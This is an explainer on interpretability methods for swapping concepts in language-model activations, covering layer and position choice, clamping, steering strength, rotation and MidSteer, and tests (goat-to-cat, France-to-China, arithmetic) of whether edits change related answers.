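An edit can be made too early or too late. In the first few layers, the model has not yet combined "bearded", "horned" and "farm animal" into the concept of a goat, so there is little of that concept to replace, and later layers can still reconstruct it from the words. Once the model has computed the answer "grass", an edit to the goat concept is too late to change it.

Anthropic's researchers number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. Their lens gives mostly noise in the first third, and in the last few layers it switches to the word the model is about to produce. The remaining band runs from a little under 40 percent to shortly before the end. In one experiment on a choice between repeating and switching, they read the model's strategy from layers 38 to 79.

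The best layers within this band depend on which step the researcher wants to change. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 was the first to reach the top of the lens ranking, at around layer 71. The next result, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Replacing activations at different depths confirmed that the model used the results in that order. An edit to 21 has to come before the model uses it to calculate 42, because later layers might no longer use 21.

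The same concept can also affect the model's behavior differently at different depths. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model needed the earlier lens vectors for a concept to avoid mentioning it, but only the later ones to name it. If an edit fails at one depth, researchers should therefore try others before concluding that the vector is wrong.

Many studies use a fixed layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, edited seven models at 75 percent of their depth (layer 24 in Llama 3.1 8B). This makes comparisons between formulas fair, and it may be fine for sentiment, which they were steering. In the arithmetic example, however, the same depth would fall between the first and second steps. It is safer to try several windows of layers on a few practice questions, then use the chosen window for the test questions.

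### One position or all of them

In the prompt "The bearded, horned farm animal that climbs steep rocks eats mostly", the model might represent the goat at "animal", at "rocks" and at "mostly". If the researcher edits only "mostly", attention in the next layer can copy the goat representation back from one of the other positions. Anthropic's researchers therefore made their swaps at every position in two-hop questions.

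Editing at every position is less risky with a swap than with addition, since a swap does very little where neither concept is present. But it goes wrong when the text contains both concepts. In "The goat chased the cat, and the one with horns then ate some", swapping everywhere would turn the goat into a cat and the cat into a goat, and it would be hard to predict which one the model would then treat as having horns. In that case, the researcher has to choose positions by hand or use a one-way edit.

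Editing only some positions can also help locate where the model gets its information. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and a question about it. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question's tokens and left the passage's activations unchanged. When the question asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The representation at the question was enough to determine that answer, even though the model could still attend to the Spanish text.

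### Holding the edit through several layers

Each layer after the edit adds to the residual stream, and may add some of the goat concept because the description is still in the prompt. A researcher can counter this by holding, or clamping, the edit through a band of layers.

Repeating the swap at every layer doesn't work, because a second swap undoes the first. In the worked example, the first swap leaves 0.5 units of goat and 3 of cat. Suppose the next layer adds 1 unit of goat, making 1.5 of goat and 3 of cat. Another swap would give 3 units of goat and 1.5 of cat, making goat the stronger concept again.

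One solution is to decide in advance what the amounts should be. The researcher reads c from a clean run at the same layer and position, calculates target amounts c*, and corrects whatever the edited run contains:

c* = c + α(σ(c) − c)

h ← h + V(c* − V†h)

At the first edited layer, this is the same as the ordinary swap. If the clean amounts at the next layer are still 3 and 0.5, the target is 0.5 and 3, so the correction removes the extra unit of goat and leaves the amount of cat unchanged.

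A weaker correction would leave some of the goat concept in place. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) treats layers as steps in time and steering as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. It defines the error as the average difference between activations that have the desired property and activations that don't. The paper proves that if each correction is proportional to the current error, the error stays bounded for suitable settings but doesn't disappear, because differences between prompts keep disturbing it.

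For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the edit halves the amount of goat at each layer, and each layer then adds 1 unit back. Starting from 3 units, the amounts after successive edits are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, approaching 1 but never falling below it. A full clamp removes the whole error at each edited layer, but it also overrides changes that may be useful, such as dropping the animal once the model has computed the animal's diet. This is another reason to keep the band of edited layers no wider than necessary.

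Clamping to a clean run works only while the two runs contain the same tokens. Once the edited model writes "meat" where the clean model writes "grass", the positions no longer correspond. For longer answers, the researcher can swap the amounts in the edited run at the first layer of the band and hold those values through the band's remaining layers.

### Choosing the strength

The effect of a value such as α = 5 depends on the lengths of the vector and the activation. Adding 5 units to an activation of length 10 changes its direction a lot, while adding them to one of length 500 barely changes it.

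Activation lengths can vary widely. Aparin and Gaintseva measured their standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was 8 percent across the last tokens of different prompts but 140 percent across all prompt tokens, largely because the first token has an unusually long activation. In Gemma 2 9B, it was 53 percent even across last tokens. Adding the same vector everywhere therefore edits some positions much more strongly than others, and a setting that works in one model may be far too strong or too weak in another.

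One way around this is to choose the cosine similarity that the activation should have with the concept vector after the edit. Aparin and Gaintseva call this target γ. If v has length 1, r is the length of h, and γ₀ is the similarity before the edit, the required strength is

α = r(γ√(1 − γ₀²) / √(1 − γ²) − γ₀)

In the worked example, r is 3.88 and the similarity with "cat" is 0.59. Raising the similarity to 0.8 requires α = 1.87. An activation pointing in the same direction but twice as long would require α = 3.73.

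The swap needs this correction less because it takes its amounts from the activation itself. If h doubles, the amounts of goat and cat double, and so does the edit. This makes it easier to reuse the same α across prompts, and 1 is a natural starting point.

### Rotating instead of adding

Addition usually changes both the direction of an activation and its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats steering as a rotation in a plane, with addition and removal as special cases. The plane should contain the concept's direction and be at right angles to the directions of unrelated concepts. The rotation leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged, which should limit interference with other concepts.

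Rotation makes sense if models represent a concept by an activation's direction rather than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this with datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained linear classifiers on the raw activations, on the same activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. For the sentiment of short film reviews in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 92.5 percent with raw activations, 92.4 percent with scaled activations and 53.4 percent with lengths alone. The pattern was similar in all seven models, so almost all the information the classifiers could use was in the direction.

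Preserving an activation's length is not necessarily best. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation to a target similarity and then either kept its original length or made it 20 percent longer. They measured the change in the steered property, such as the share of positive reviews, and in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. The table gives averages, with perplexity as a multiple of its value without an edit.

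| Target similarity γ | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task change in points, same length | Task change in points, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise that the longer activations reduce perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at the highest strength, but this is a drop from 152 times the normal value to 84 times, and the model is useless at either level. The middle rows are more informative, because there raising the target from 0.3 to 0.5 gains at most about one percentage point on the task and multiplies perplexity by roughly four. For these concepts, at least, there is little reason to go much beyond 0.3.

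They suggest that a strong rotation at fixed length leaves less room for other information. This fits the geometry, since rotating an activation toward v without changing its length shrinks the part at right angles to v, while adding v leaves that part unchanged. If an activation starts at right angles to v, rotating it to a similarity of 0.7 shrinks that part to 71 percent of its original size. Adding v to reach the same similarity makes the activation 40 percent longer. In their tests, addition did less damage than rotation at high strength.

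Keeping the length fixed did not help in the other comparisons either. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed vector and then restored the original length, they got nearly the same results as with plain addition. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserves length, but at high strength it raised perplexity much more.

The study also tested whether the rest of the activation matters. It kept the activation's length and its similarity to the concept fixed, and rotated the rest by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by a little over 20 percent compared with the same edit without the rotation. This supports leaving everything outside the chosen vectors unchanged, as the swap does. The study edited one layer per model and included no concrete things like goats, so its best values of γ may not apply to such concepts.

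### Switching with the least disturbance

The swap leaves everything at right angles to "goat" and "cat" unchanged, but other concepts, such as "sheep" or "farm", probably overlap with those two vectors. Gaintseva and colleagues looked for the edit that disturbs activations least on average while still making the switch. They considered all affine edits, which multiply h by a table A and add a constant b, and minimised

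average of |Ah + b − h|²

under a condition that depends on the goal. Let Z_goat be 1 for texts about goats and 0 for all others. The covariance Cov(h, Z_goat) is then the average goat activation minus the overall average, multiplied by the share of texts that are about goats. The conditions are:

| Method | Condition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Cov(Ah + b, Z_goat) = 0 | Erase "goat" |
| LEACE-Switch | Cov(Ah + b, Z_goat) = −Cov(h, Z_goat) | Exchange goat and non-goat |
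| MidSteer | Cov(Ah + b, Z_goat) = Cov(h, Z_cat) | Turn goat into cat |

LEACE is an older method for erasing concepts, and the other two are new. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that if the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, ordinary removal is the same as LEACE, and the reflection at β = 2 is the same as LEACE-Switch. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so the simpler edits disturb them more than necessary.

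For a single pair of concepts, the MidSteer solution simplifies to

h ← h + β a(h)(t − s), where a(h) = sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Here s and t are the covariances for "goat" and "cat", and μ and Σ are again the mean and covariance of the activations. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse is used instead.) Like the swap, the edit moves from goat towards cat. But the distance a(h) measures only goat, so the edit should have little effect on a prompt about cats.

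One of their tests switched dogs to cats, much like the invented goat example. They estimated s and t from 1,000 prompts per concept and Σ from 50,000 general prompts, although about 5,000 would have been enough. They edited the output of every attention layer, not the residual stream. They filled 80 templates, such as "Write a short story about a {}", with each animal and generated ten answers to each prompt. A second model rated each answer's relevance to dogs, cats and other subjects from 0 to 10. The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

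| Edit and strength β | Dog prompts: dog / cat | Cat prompts: dog / cat | Wolf prompts: wolf / cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
| Reflection, 2 | 6.8 / 3.8 | 8.3 / 1.9 | 9.5 / 0.1 |
| LEACE-Switch, 2 | 6.5 / 3.6 | 6.8 / 3.4 | 9.5 / 0.1 |
| MidSteer, 1 | 9.5 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
| MidSteer, 2 | 2.2 / 7.7 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 9.4 / 0.1 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.7 / 9.2 | 0.1 / 9.7 | 9.2 / 0.4 |
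| MidSteer, 5 | 0.1 / 9.7 | 0.1 / 9.8 | 6.3 / 3.9 |

MidSteer clearly does best here. At β = 3, its answers to dog prompts are almost entirely about cats, and its answers to cat prompts are still about cats. The reflection and LEACE-Switch change many answers to cat prompts into answers about dogs, as expected from edits that work in both directions.

The theory predicts the right strength less well. MidSteer should complete the switch at β = 1, but in Llama 2 that setting does almost nothing. The guarantee covers only the average activation at each edited layer, not the text the model generates. The prompts also contain the word "dog", which the residual stream can carry past the edited attention outputs, and this may be why a stronger edit was necessary. In SDXL, an image generator, β = 1 was enough to turn horses into motorcycles.

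At β = 5, cats begin to appear in responses to prompts about other concepts, especially similar ones. The cat score reaches 3.9 for wolf prompts and 2.0 for both cows and pigs, but only 0.3 for legislators. The best strength also differs between models. At β = 3, a different judge gave Llama 2 an average dog score of 1.9 and Qwen2.5 14B a score of 4.8. Results were weaker for an abstract pair, toxicity and helpfulness. In Llama 2, even β = 5 reduced the toxicity score only from 0.371 to 0.281.

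All of these scores measure what the answers are about, not whether facts about dogs have become the matching facts about cats. The evidence for Anthropic's swap is therefore more relevant to a two-hop question. MidSteer suits switches that must run in one direction or on many different prompts. Because it is affine, one can also multiply A into the model's weights once. The edit then adds no computation at run time, but it is no longer strictly activation steering.

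### The procedure step by step

For the goat prompt, a held swap would go as follows:

1. Run the model without an edit. Check that the top-1 answer is "grass" or something similar, and save the activations.
2. Compute vectors for "goat" and "cat" at every layer in the band, since each layer has its own, and scale each pair to the same length.
3. Start with a band from about 40 percent of the model's depth to a few layers before the end. Use practice questions to narrow it.
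4. Select all token positions, unless the prompt contains both animals.
5. At each selected layer and position, calculate the clean amounts c = V†h. If there is no more goat than cat anywhere, stop and look for a better vector or layer, because the swap will have nothing to exchange.
6. Set α = 1 and calculate the target amounts c* = c + α(σ(c) − c).
7. Run the same prompt again. At each selected layer and position, replace h with h + V(c* − V†h), then let the model continue.
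8. Compare the new top-1 answer with the clean one. If it is still "grass", try α = 2 before trying anything larger.
9. Run the same edit on a few prompts that have nothing to do with goats or cats. If their answers change, reduce α or narrow the band.
10. Fix the vectors, layers, position rule and α, and leave them alone when asking about the animal's young, its sound and its legs.

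## Testing whether related answers change too

After setting up the swap, the researcher asks other questions about the same animal without changing the edit. Each later answer then tests a prediction that could fail. If the researcher instead tuned α until "kids" became "kittens", then tuned it again until "bleat" became "meow", both changes would be easier to get but would show less, because each answer would have had its own edit.

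### A set of questions for goat to cat

The table below outlines such a test. It lists the answers expected if the edit works, not experimental results.

| The unnamed animal... | Expected without the edit | Expected with the edit | Other answers that fit a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| eats mostly | grass | meat | fish, mice |
| has young called | kids | kittens | none |
| makes a sound called a | bleat | meow | purr, hiss |
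| usually lives in a | barn | house | home, flat |
| has this many legs | 4 | 4 | none |

The question about the animal's home is the hardest to make fair. If the prompt describes a "farm animal", the model can get from "farm" to "barn" without identifying the animal, and no edit to the goat concept would prevent that. The prompt "The animal whose hair becomes cashmere usually lives in a" avoids this shortcut. Describing the goat differently in each prompt also helps, so that the prompts have as little as possible in common besides the goat.

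Before the edit, the researcher has to check whether the model answers each question correctly. If it can't correctly name young goats as kids, its failure to say "kittens" after the edit is hard to interpret.

Two more checks take very little extra work. The swap works in both directions, so the same edit should make the model answer a prompt about a cat as if it were about a goat. The edit should also not affect other animals, so a prompt about a sheep should still give "lambs". If it gives "kittens", the edit has changed something broader than the concept of a goat, perhaps farm animals in general.

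### One swap, four questions, 192 trials

The closest published test to this design is in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers used prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and made the same France-to-China swap for each prompt. The swap changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

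These prompts name the country, while the goat prompt only describes the animal, and naming the concept could make a swap harder. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how a model handles "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at the token "Jordan", before the rest of the sentence shows which of them is needed. If a model did the same at the token "France", "Paris" might already be in the activations before the edit, and swapping the country would be too late to remove it. The France result suggests that this isn't a serious obstacle for countries, at least in the layers that Anthropic edited.

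Anthropic's researchers extended the France and China test to a systematic set of trials in four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items and four questions. Each item could be changed into any of the other three, which gave 12 ordered pairs. Testing every pair on all four questions gave 48 trials per category and 192 in total. A trial succeeded if the target item's answer became the model's top-1 answer.

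Of the 192 trials, 76 succeeded at the ordinary strength (α = 1). The paper gives exact counts for countries and number words, and subtracting these from the total gives the combined count for the other two categories.

| Category | Trials | Successes at α = 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 48 | 42 | 88% |
| Months and animals together | 96 | 34 | 35% |
| Number words | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 192 | 76 | 40% |

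Months did better than animals, so animals can account for at most 16 of those 34 successes, or no more than a third of the animal trials. The researchers also say that animal swaps rarely succeeded. This low success rate is a much better guide to what would happen with a goat and a cat than the France example. The paper's text doesn't name the four questions about animals, so we can't tell from it whether diet was one of them.

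When a swap failed, the top-1 answer was usually still the correct one for the original item, and the target's answer often appeared further down the ranking. The edit seems to push in the right direction but not far enough. The effect of doubling its strength supports this: successful swaps rose to 101 of 192 (53 percent). Failures were concentrated where the source concept was only weakly present before the edit.

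### What a top-1 answer counts

The top-1 criterion depends only on which token is most likely. In one invented trial with the goat prompt, the edit raises "meat" from 1 to 30 percent and lowers "grass" from 60 to 31 percent. In a second invented trial, "meat" rises from 26 to 27 percent and "grass" falls from 27 to 26 percent. Only the second edit counts as a success, although the first changed the probabilities far more.

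A mechanical check can also reject correct answers. If the expected answer is "meat" and the model answers "fish", the check records a failure, even though the edit has plainly moved the answer away from "grass". Facts about countries have fewer acceptable alternatives, but China's currency can still be given as "yuan" or "renminbi", and its language as "Chinese" or "Mandarin". The researcher should therefore write down the acceptable answers before running the edit, because it is tempting to accept more of them after seeing the results.

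Success rates from different experiments often can't be compared, because looser criteria give higher rates. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model silently chose something from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping in another item with Jacobian lens vectors put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. This is more than twice the 40 percent above, but the model only had to name the new item, not use it, and the item didn't have to be its top answer.

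A top-1 check also covers only one token, so it can't show whether a model that answers "meat" would go on to describe a cat hunting or return to the goat in the next sentence. Testing that requires letting the model keep writing and reading the result.

### Why 40 percent is both strong evidence and poor reliability

A competent model almost never gives Beijing as the capital of France, so when it does after an edit, the edit is the obvious cause. Such answers are therefore evidence that the edit affects the model's answers, even if the success rate doesn't pass 50 percent or any other threshold.

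Edits to countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and it is hard to see how edits that ignored their target could get close to that. Such an edit might damage "France" so badly that the model falls back on the same other country regardless of the target. For a given question and source, the model would then give the same answer for all three targets. If the three targets have different correct answers, at most one can match, which limits these edits to 16 successes in 48 trials. The limit is higher for questions where targets share an answer, such as the continent.

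This argument doesn't work for animals, because their total of 16 or fewer is within the limit. A blind edit would reach that limit only with a lot of luck, since the fallback animal would always have to be one of the other three in the test. A blind edit also would not explain why the original answer usually remained when a swap failed. Still, the count for animals is much weaker evidence of a shared representation than the count for countries.

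The country trials also put bounds on how often all four answers changed together. The researchers asked four questions for each of 12 pairs, and there were six failures. If the failures fell on six different pairs, all four answers were correct for the other six pairs. If they fell on only two pairs, the fewest possible, all four were correct for the other ten. One exchange therefore changed every related answer that the researchers checked for between half and five sixths of the pairs, so the France-to-China result was not an isolated case.

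At the ordinary strength, someone who tries to change what a model is reasoning about, knowing nothing about the concept beforehand, would fail more often than not. *J-Space* similarly concludes that the result is meaningful evidence of reuse but not of perfect control.

The 40 percent also depends on which categories the researchers included. Testing only countries would have given 88 percent, and testing only number words would have given zero. The 192 trials are not independent, because each item's vector is used in 24 of them, 12 times as the source and 12 times as the target. One poor vector can therefore cause many failures. The success rate for a particular category is more useful than a single rate for all concept swaps.

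### Concepts that the prompt never names

The goat prompt is a two-hop question, like the spider prompt whose answer changed from "8" to "6". Anthropic's researchers repeated that test on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

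Sonnet and Opus have the same result, and Haiku differs from them by eight prompts out of 50. This is weak evidence that swaps work better in larger models.

The difference between 70 and 40 percent is hard to interpret because the two tests differ in several ways. The two-hop prompts covered a different mix of concepts and didn't name them. Each prompt also asked only one question, so this test shows that the model used the intermediate concept, but not that several computations shared it. Testing whether an edit has replaced "goat" with "cat" across related answers would require prompts that don't name the animal and several questions about it.

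The result doesn't seem to depend on the Jacobian lens alone. In a test with 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers averaged vectors over varied prompts, then split each average into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components produced the expected answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for ordinary lens vectors. Swapping the remainders, which held most of the variance, produced the expected answer in 28 percent.

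Some other examples involve plans and decisions. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model must have been using the planned ending to choose that word.

Another prompt gave the model a series of choices ending in A, along with whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. Depending on the outcome, words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the lens at the end of the prompt. Swapping them changed the answer from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad one. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing because he sees no good reason for the activation at a full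 stop to represent "repeat" or "switch" unless the model will use that decision to pick a letter.

The experiment with the Spanish passage from the previous section comes closer to a full set of such tests. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens made the model name French as the language of the passage, give "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and give the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. Across eight passages, the answers to questions like these changed to match the edit on essentially every trial, but the output on tasks such as continuing the passage did not. A greeting and an old currency have little in common apart from the language or country they belong to, so this is good evidence for a shared representation.

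Swaps can change a number the model is working with, even though number words scored zero in the larger test. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 how many characters were in a line of text, and it answered "46". When they swapped every number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties, the answer became "65", one less than the exact counterpart, 66. When they asked for the first letter of the count instead, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". That question couldn't reveal an off-by-one error like the first, because every number in the sixties starts with "S". The answers followed the edit reliably across 11 passages.

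### Earlier edits with groups of features

The idea of replacing a hidden intermediate concept is slightly older than the method used in these tests. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's intermediate concept from Texas to California, and its answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They found the features to edit with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. The model still answered with a capital, so the edit had replaced the state without replacing the question.

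Anthropic warns that this method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of its findings may be artifacts of the tools. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. A successful edit on one prompt is strong evidence about that prompt, but running hundreds of trials is difficult when each prompt takes hours to analyze.

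In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues automated the search for features and tested far more combinations, using the open model Gemma 2 2B. They ran prompts through sparse autoencoders, one for each layer, and kept the five strongest features at each token. They then linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity across the tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed features that are active in more than 1 percent of ordinary text, the remaining features formed separate groups. Some groups corresponded to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, meaning the kind of fact requested, such as a capital city.

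To replace China with Nigeria, the researchers set the features in the China group to zero and raised those in the Nigeria group. They could also replace "capital" with "language", or make both changes at once. They tested three kinds of task: naming the capital, currency or language of ten countries, translating 11 English words into three languages, and changing eight verbs, such as into the past tense or a synonym. The unedited model answered all of these correctly. The researchers worded the test questions differently from the prompts they had used to find the groups.

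The table gives the share of edits that produced the answer expected for the new concept, the new relation or both.

| Edit | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept, same relation | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Same concept, new relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| New concept and new relation | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For countries, editing the same group of features changed all three facts, with success rates of 98 percent for capitals, 93 percent for currencies and 96 percent for languages. The last row of the table shows a harder test, which changes both the country and the question. For example, a prompt about China's capital can end in "English" after the edit replaces China with Nigeria and asks for the language instead of the capital. For this to work, the model must represent the country and the question separately enough for the researchers to change both,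 and still combine them afterwards.

The runner-up answers are also informative. After the edit from China to Nigeria, the model gave "English" a probability of 71 percent when asked about the language. The next most likely answers, with only a few percent each, were "Yoruba", "Igbo" and the first part of "Hausa", all languages of Nigeria. An edit that only promoted the word "English" would not be expected to raise the others. A top-1 score leaves out this information, so it is worth saving the whole list of likely answers.

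Verbs did much worse. Edits involving "possess" succeeded 6 percent of the time and those involving "sink" 20 percent, whether the edit added or removed the verb. Deng and colleagues think their method did not find stable groups for these verbs. If so, the low scores reflect a poor choice of features and are weak evidence about whether the model has a shared representation of "sink".

For country facts and translations, the researchers defined a concept's group as the features that appeared for that concept under every relation. This excluded features that appeared only for China's capital, for example, and favoured features that could change several answers. That is sensible if the aim is to find a good edit, but the 96 percent success rate is for a carefully selected set of features, spread over many layers and with a tuned strength. It would be wrong to expect the same from a single vector.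 Countries also did better than other concepts in Anthropic's tests, which used a different model and a different way of finding vectors. Countries are clearly a favourable case, so changing country facts alone is an easy test for a method.

### Steering which animals come next

Animals have had less attention, but Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, edited models while the models were listing animals. They asked five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named several animals from one cluster, such as sea animals, before moving to another.

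The researchers used the Jacobian lens on the four models for which it was available. They found that labels such as "water" became more active in the middle layers before a model moved to that category. A model also became more likely to switch as fewer unused animals from its current category appeared among the 25 strongest lens readings. The researchers then built steering vectors from these activations and used them to make models switch to a chosen category.

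This shows that editing a general label can influence which animals a model names, and that one label can lead to many different animals. It isn't evidence that the model's answers about an animal change too. After naming a goat, a model steered towards "pet" might name a cat next and still answer that the goat eats grass. The study tests which concept the model chooses next, while the goat battery tests what the model does with a concept it already has.

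### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't edit Claude's activations, so they have to repeat the tests on models whose weights are public. Anthropic gave Nanda an early draft of its paper, and he and his colleagues Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Their results appear in the invited commentary by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

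They built their lens from 25 passages instead of 1,000 and had to write new test questions. They measured how much the probability of the new correct answer changed, without requiring it to become the model's most likely answer, so none of their results is directly comparable to Anthropic's 70 percent.

Multilingual swaps and swaps on prompts with typos worked. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the experiment or a less capable model.

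The two-hop questions matter most here. Swapping the intermediate concept did change the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, so the edit to "France" may have worked because its vector resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with too many closely related pairs of this kind. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the replication is stronger evidence that the swap changes answers than it is for the claim about how.

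*JLence*, an unreviewed project on GitHub, repeated the France-to-China swap on smaller models. The answers for capital, language, continent and currency all changed in two Qwen models and in Gemma 2 9B. The project also applied the same edit to a prompt about Germany, a control that the goat battery needs.

| Model | Probability of "Asia" for France's continent, after the swap | Effect of the same swap on Germany's capital |
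|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70% | "Berlin" falls from 48% to 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | "Beijing" stays at about 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | "Beijing" rises to 72% |

Only the middle model passed. After the edit, Gemma 2 9B assigned "Beijing" a probability of 72 percent as the capital of Germany and 42 percent as the capital of France. All four related answers changed for France, so the model would have passed the main test, but the edit had evidently replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France".

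The swap formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the vectors are France = (1, 0, 0), China = (0, 1, 0) and Germany = (0.6, 0, 0.8), so that Germany overlaps with France. An activation with five units of Germany is (3, 0, 4). Its France coordinate is 3 and its China coordinate is 0, so the swap changes it to (0, 3, 4). The inner product with Germany falls from 5 to 3.2, and the inner product with China rises from 0 to 3. At double strength the activation becomes (−3, 6, 4), and the inner products are 1.4 for Germany and 6 for China. The pseudoinverse corrects only for overlap between the two concepts being swapped, so it doesn't correct for Germany's overlap with France.

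One control prompt in three models isn't enough to say which models have this problem, and the results don't follow model size. But the concepts of goat and sheep probably overlap at least as much as those of France and Germany. If a swap changes both "kids" and "lambs" to "kittens", the edit is replacing farm animals with cats, and the researcher should look for a more specific goat vector before claiming anything about goats.

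## Ruling out that the edit simply inserts the answer

Even a swap that doesn't affect sheep or Germany can produce the right answer by inserting it directly. If the "ant" vector contains a little of "6" and the "spider" vector a little of "8", swapping the animals also swaps the numbers. In the goat example, the "goat" vector might contain some "grass" and the "cat" vector some "meat".

### What each explanation predicts

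Suppose activations have four numbers, for spider, ant, eight and six, and each animal's vector includes a little of its number of legs:

spider = (1, 0, 0.2, 0) and ant = (0, 1, 0, 0.2)

Five units of spider make the activation (5, 0, 1, 0). Swapping spider and ant gives (0, 5, 0, 1), and swapping eight and six gives (5, 0, 0, 1). Both swaps produce the same last two numbers. If later layers took the answer from those two numbers alone, both swaps would have the same effect at every layer. If later layers work out the number of legs from the animal, swapping the animals should take effect at earlier layers than swapping eight and six, before the model has computed an answer to swap.

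| Test | If the vector contains the answer | If the model works from the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the concepts or the answers at different depths | Both swaps work at the same depths | The concept swap works earlier |
| Ask another question about the same concept | The edit still promotes the first answer | The answer fits the new question |
| Insert the same number at two steps of a calculation | The result is the same | The results differ |

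The France-to-China swap has already given some evidence on the second test. The other two deal with the worry more directly.

### Swapping the concept and swapping the answer

Anthropic's researchers ran the first test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On two-hop prompts, they swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth, which would be about ten layers in a 60-layer model. They conclude that the model represents and uses the intermediate concept before it computes the answer.

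In Sonnet's middle layers, swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" was significantly less effective than swapping "France" for "China". In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda uses this result against a related explanation. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for "capital city", with a general "Frenchness" in both. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could then work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the question asks for a capital, and add the two without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" for "China" would still change the answer by changing the Frenchness, but swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" should work about as well.

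In the Qwen replication, however, the answer swap always worked better, so the Sonnet result can't replace a test on another model or another pair of concepts. Goats and grass often appear in the same texts, as do cats and kittens, so the goat example may well have the same problem as France and Paris.

The timing result could also be explained by the "ant" vector containing a direction for "six-legged", which later layers turn into "6". An edit that inserted this direction would take effect before an answer swap, as the researchers observed, without the model looking up a fact about ants. Asking several questions about the same animal helps rule this out, as it did with France. The researchers also plotted this comparison only for successful swaps, and with a median gap of 17 percent, some prompts could have no gap.

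### One number, two results

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test because the effect of a number depends on where it enters the calculation. In the earlier calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the steps are 21, 42 and 49. When Anthropic's researchers swapped 42 for 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 had contained 70, both swaps would have promoted 70.

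The researchers could also change the operation by swapping "doubled" for "tripled", which made the top answer 70 (21 × 3 + 7). But swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to add these numbers without using their lens vectors.

These swaps are the best evidence that an edit can change the information later steps use. They come from a single prompt, though, and Nanda's group could not replicate the arithmetic results on Qwen.

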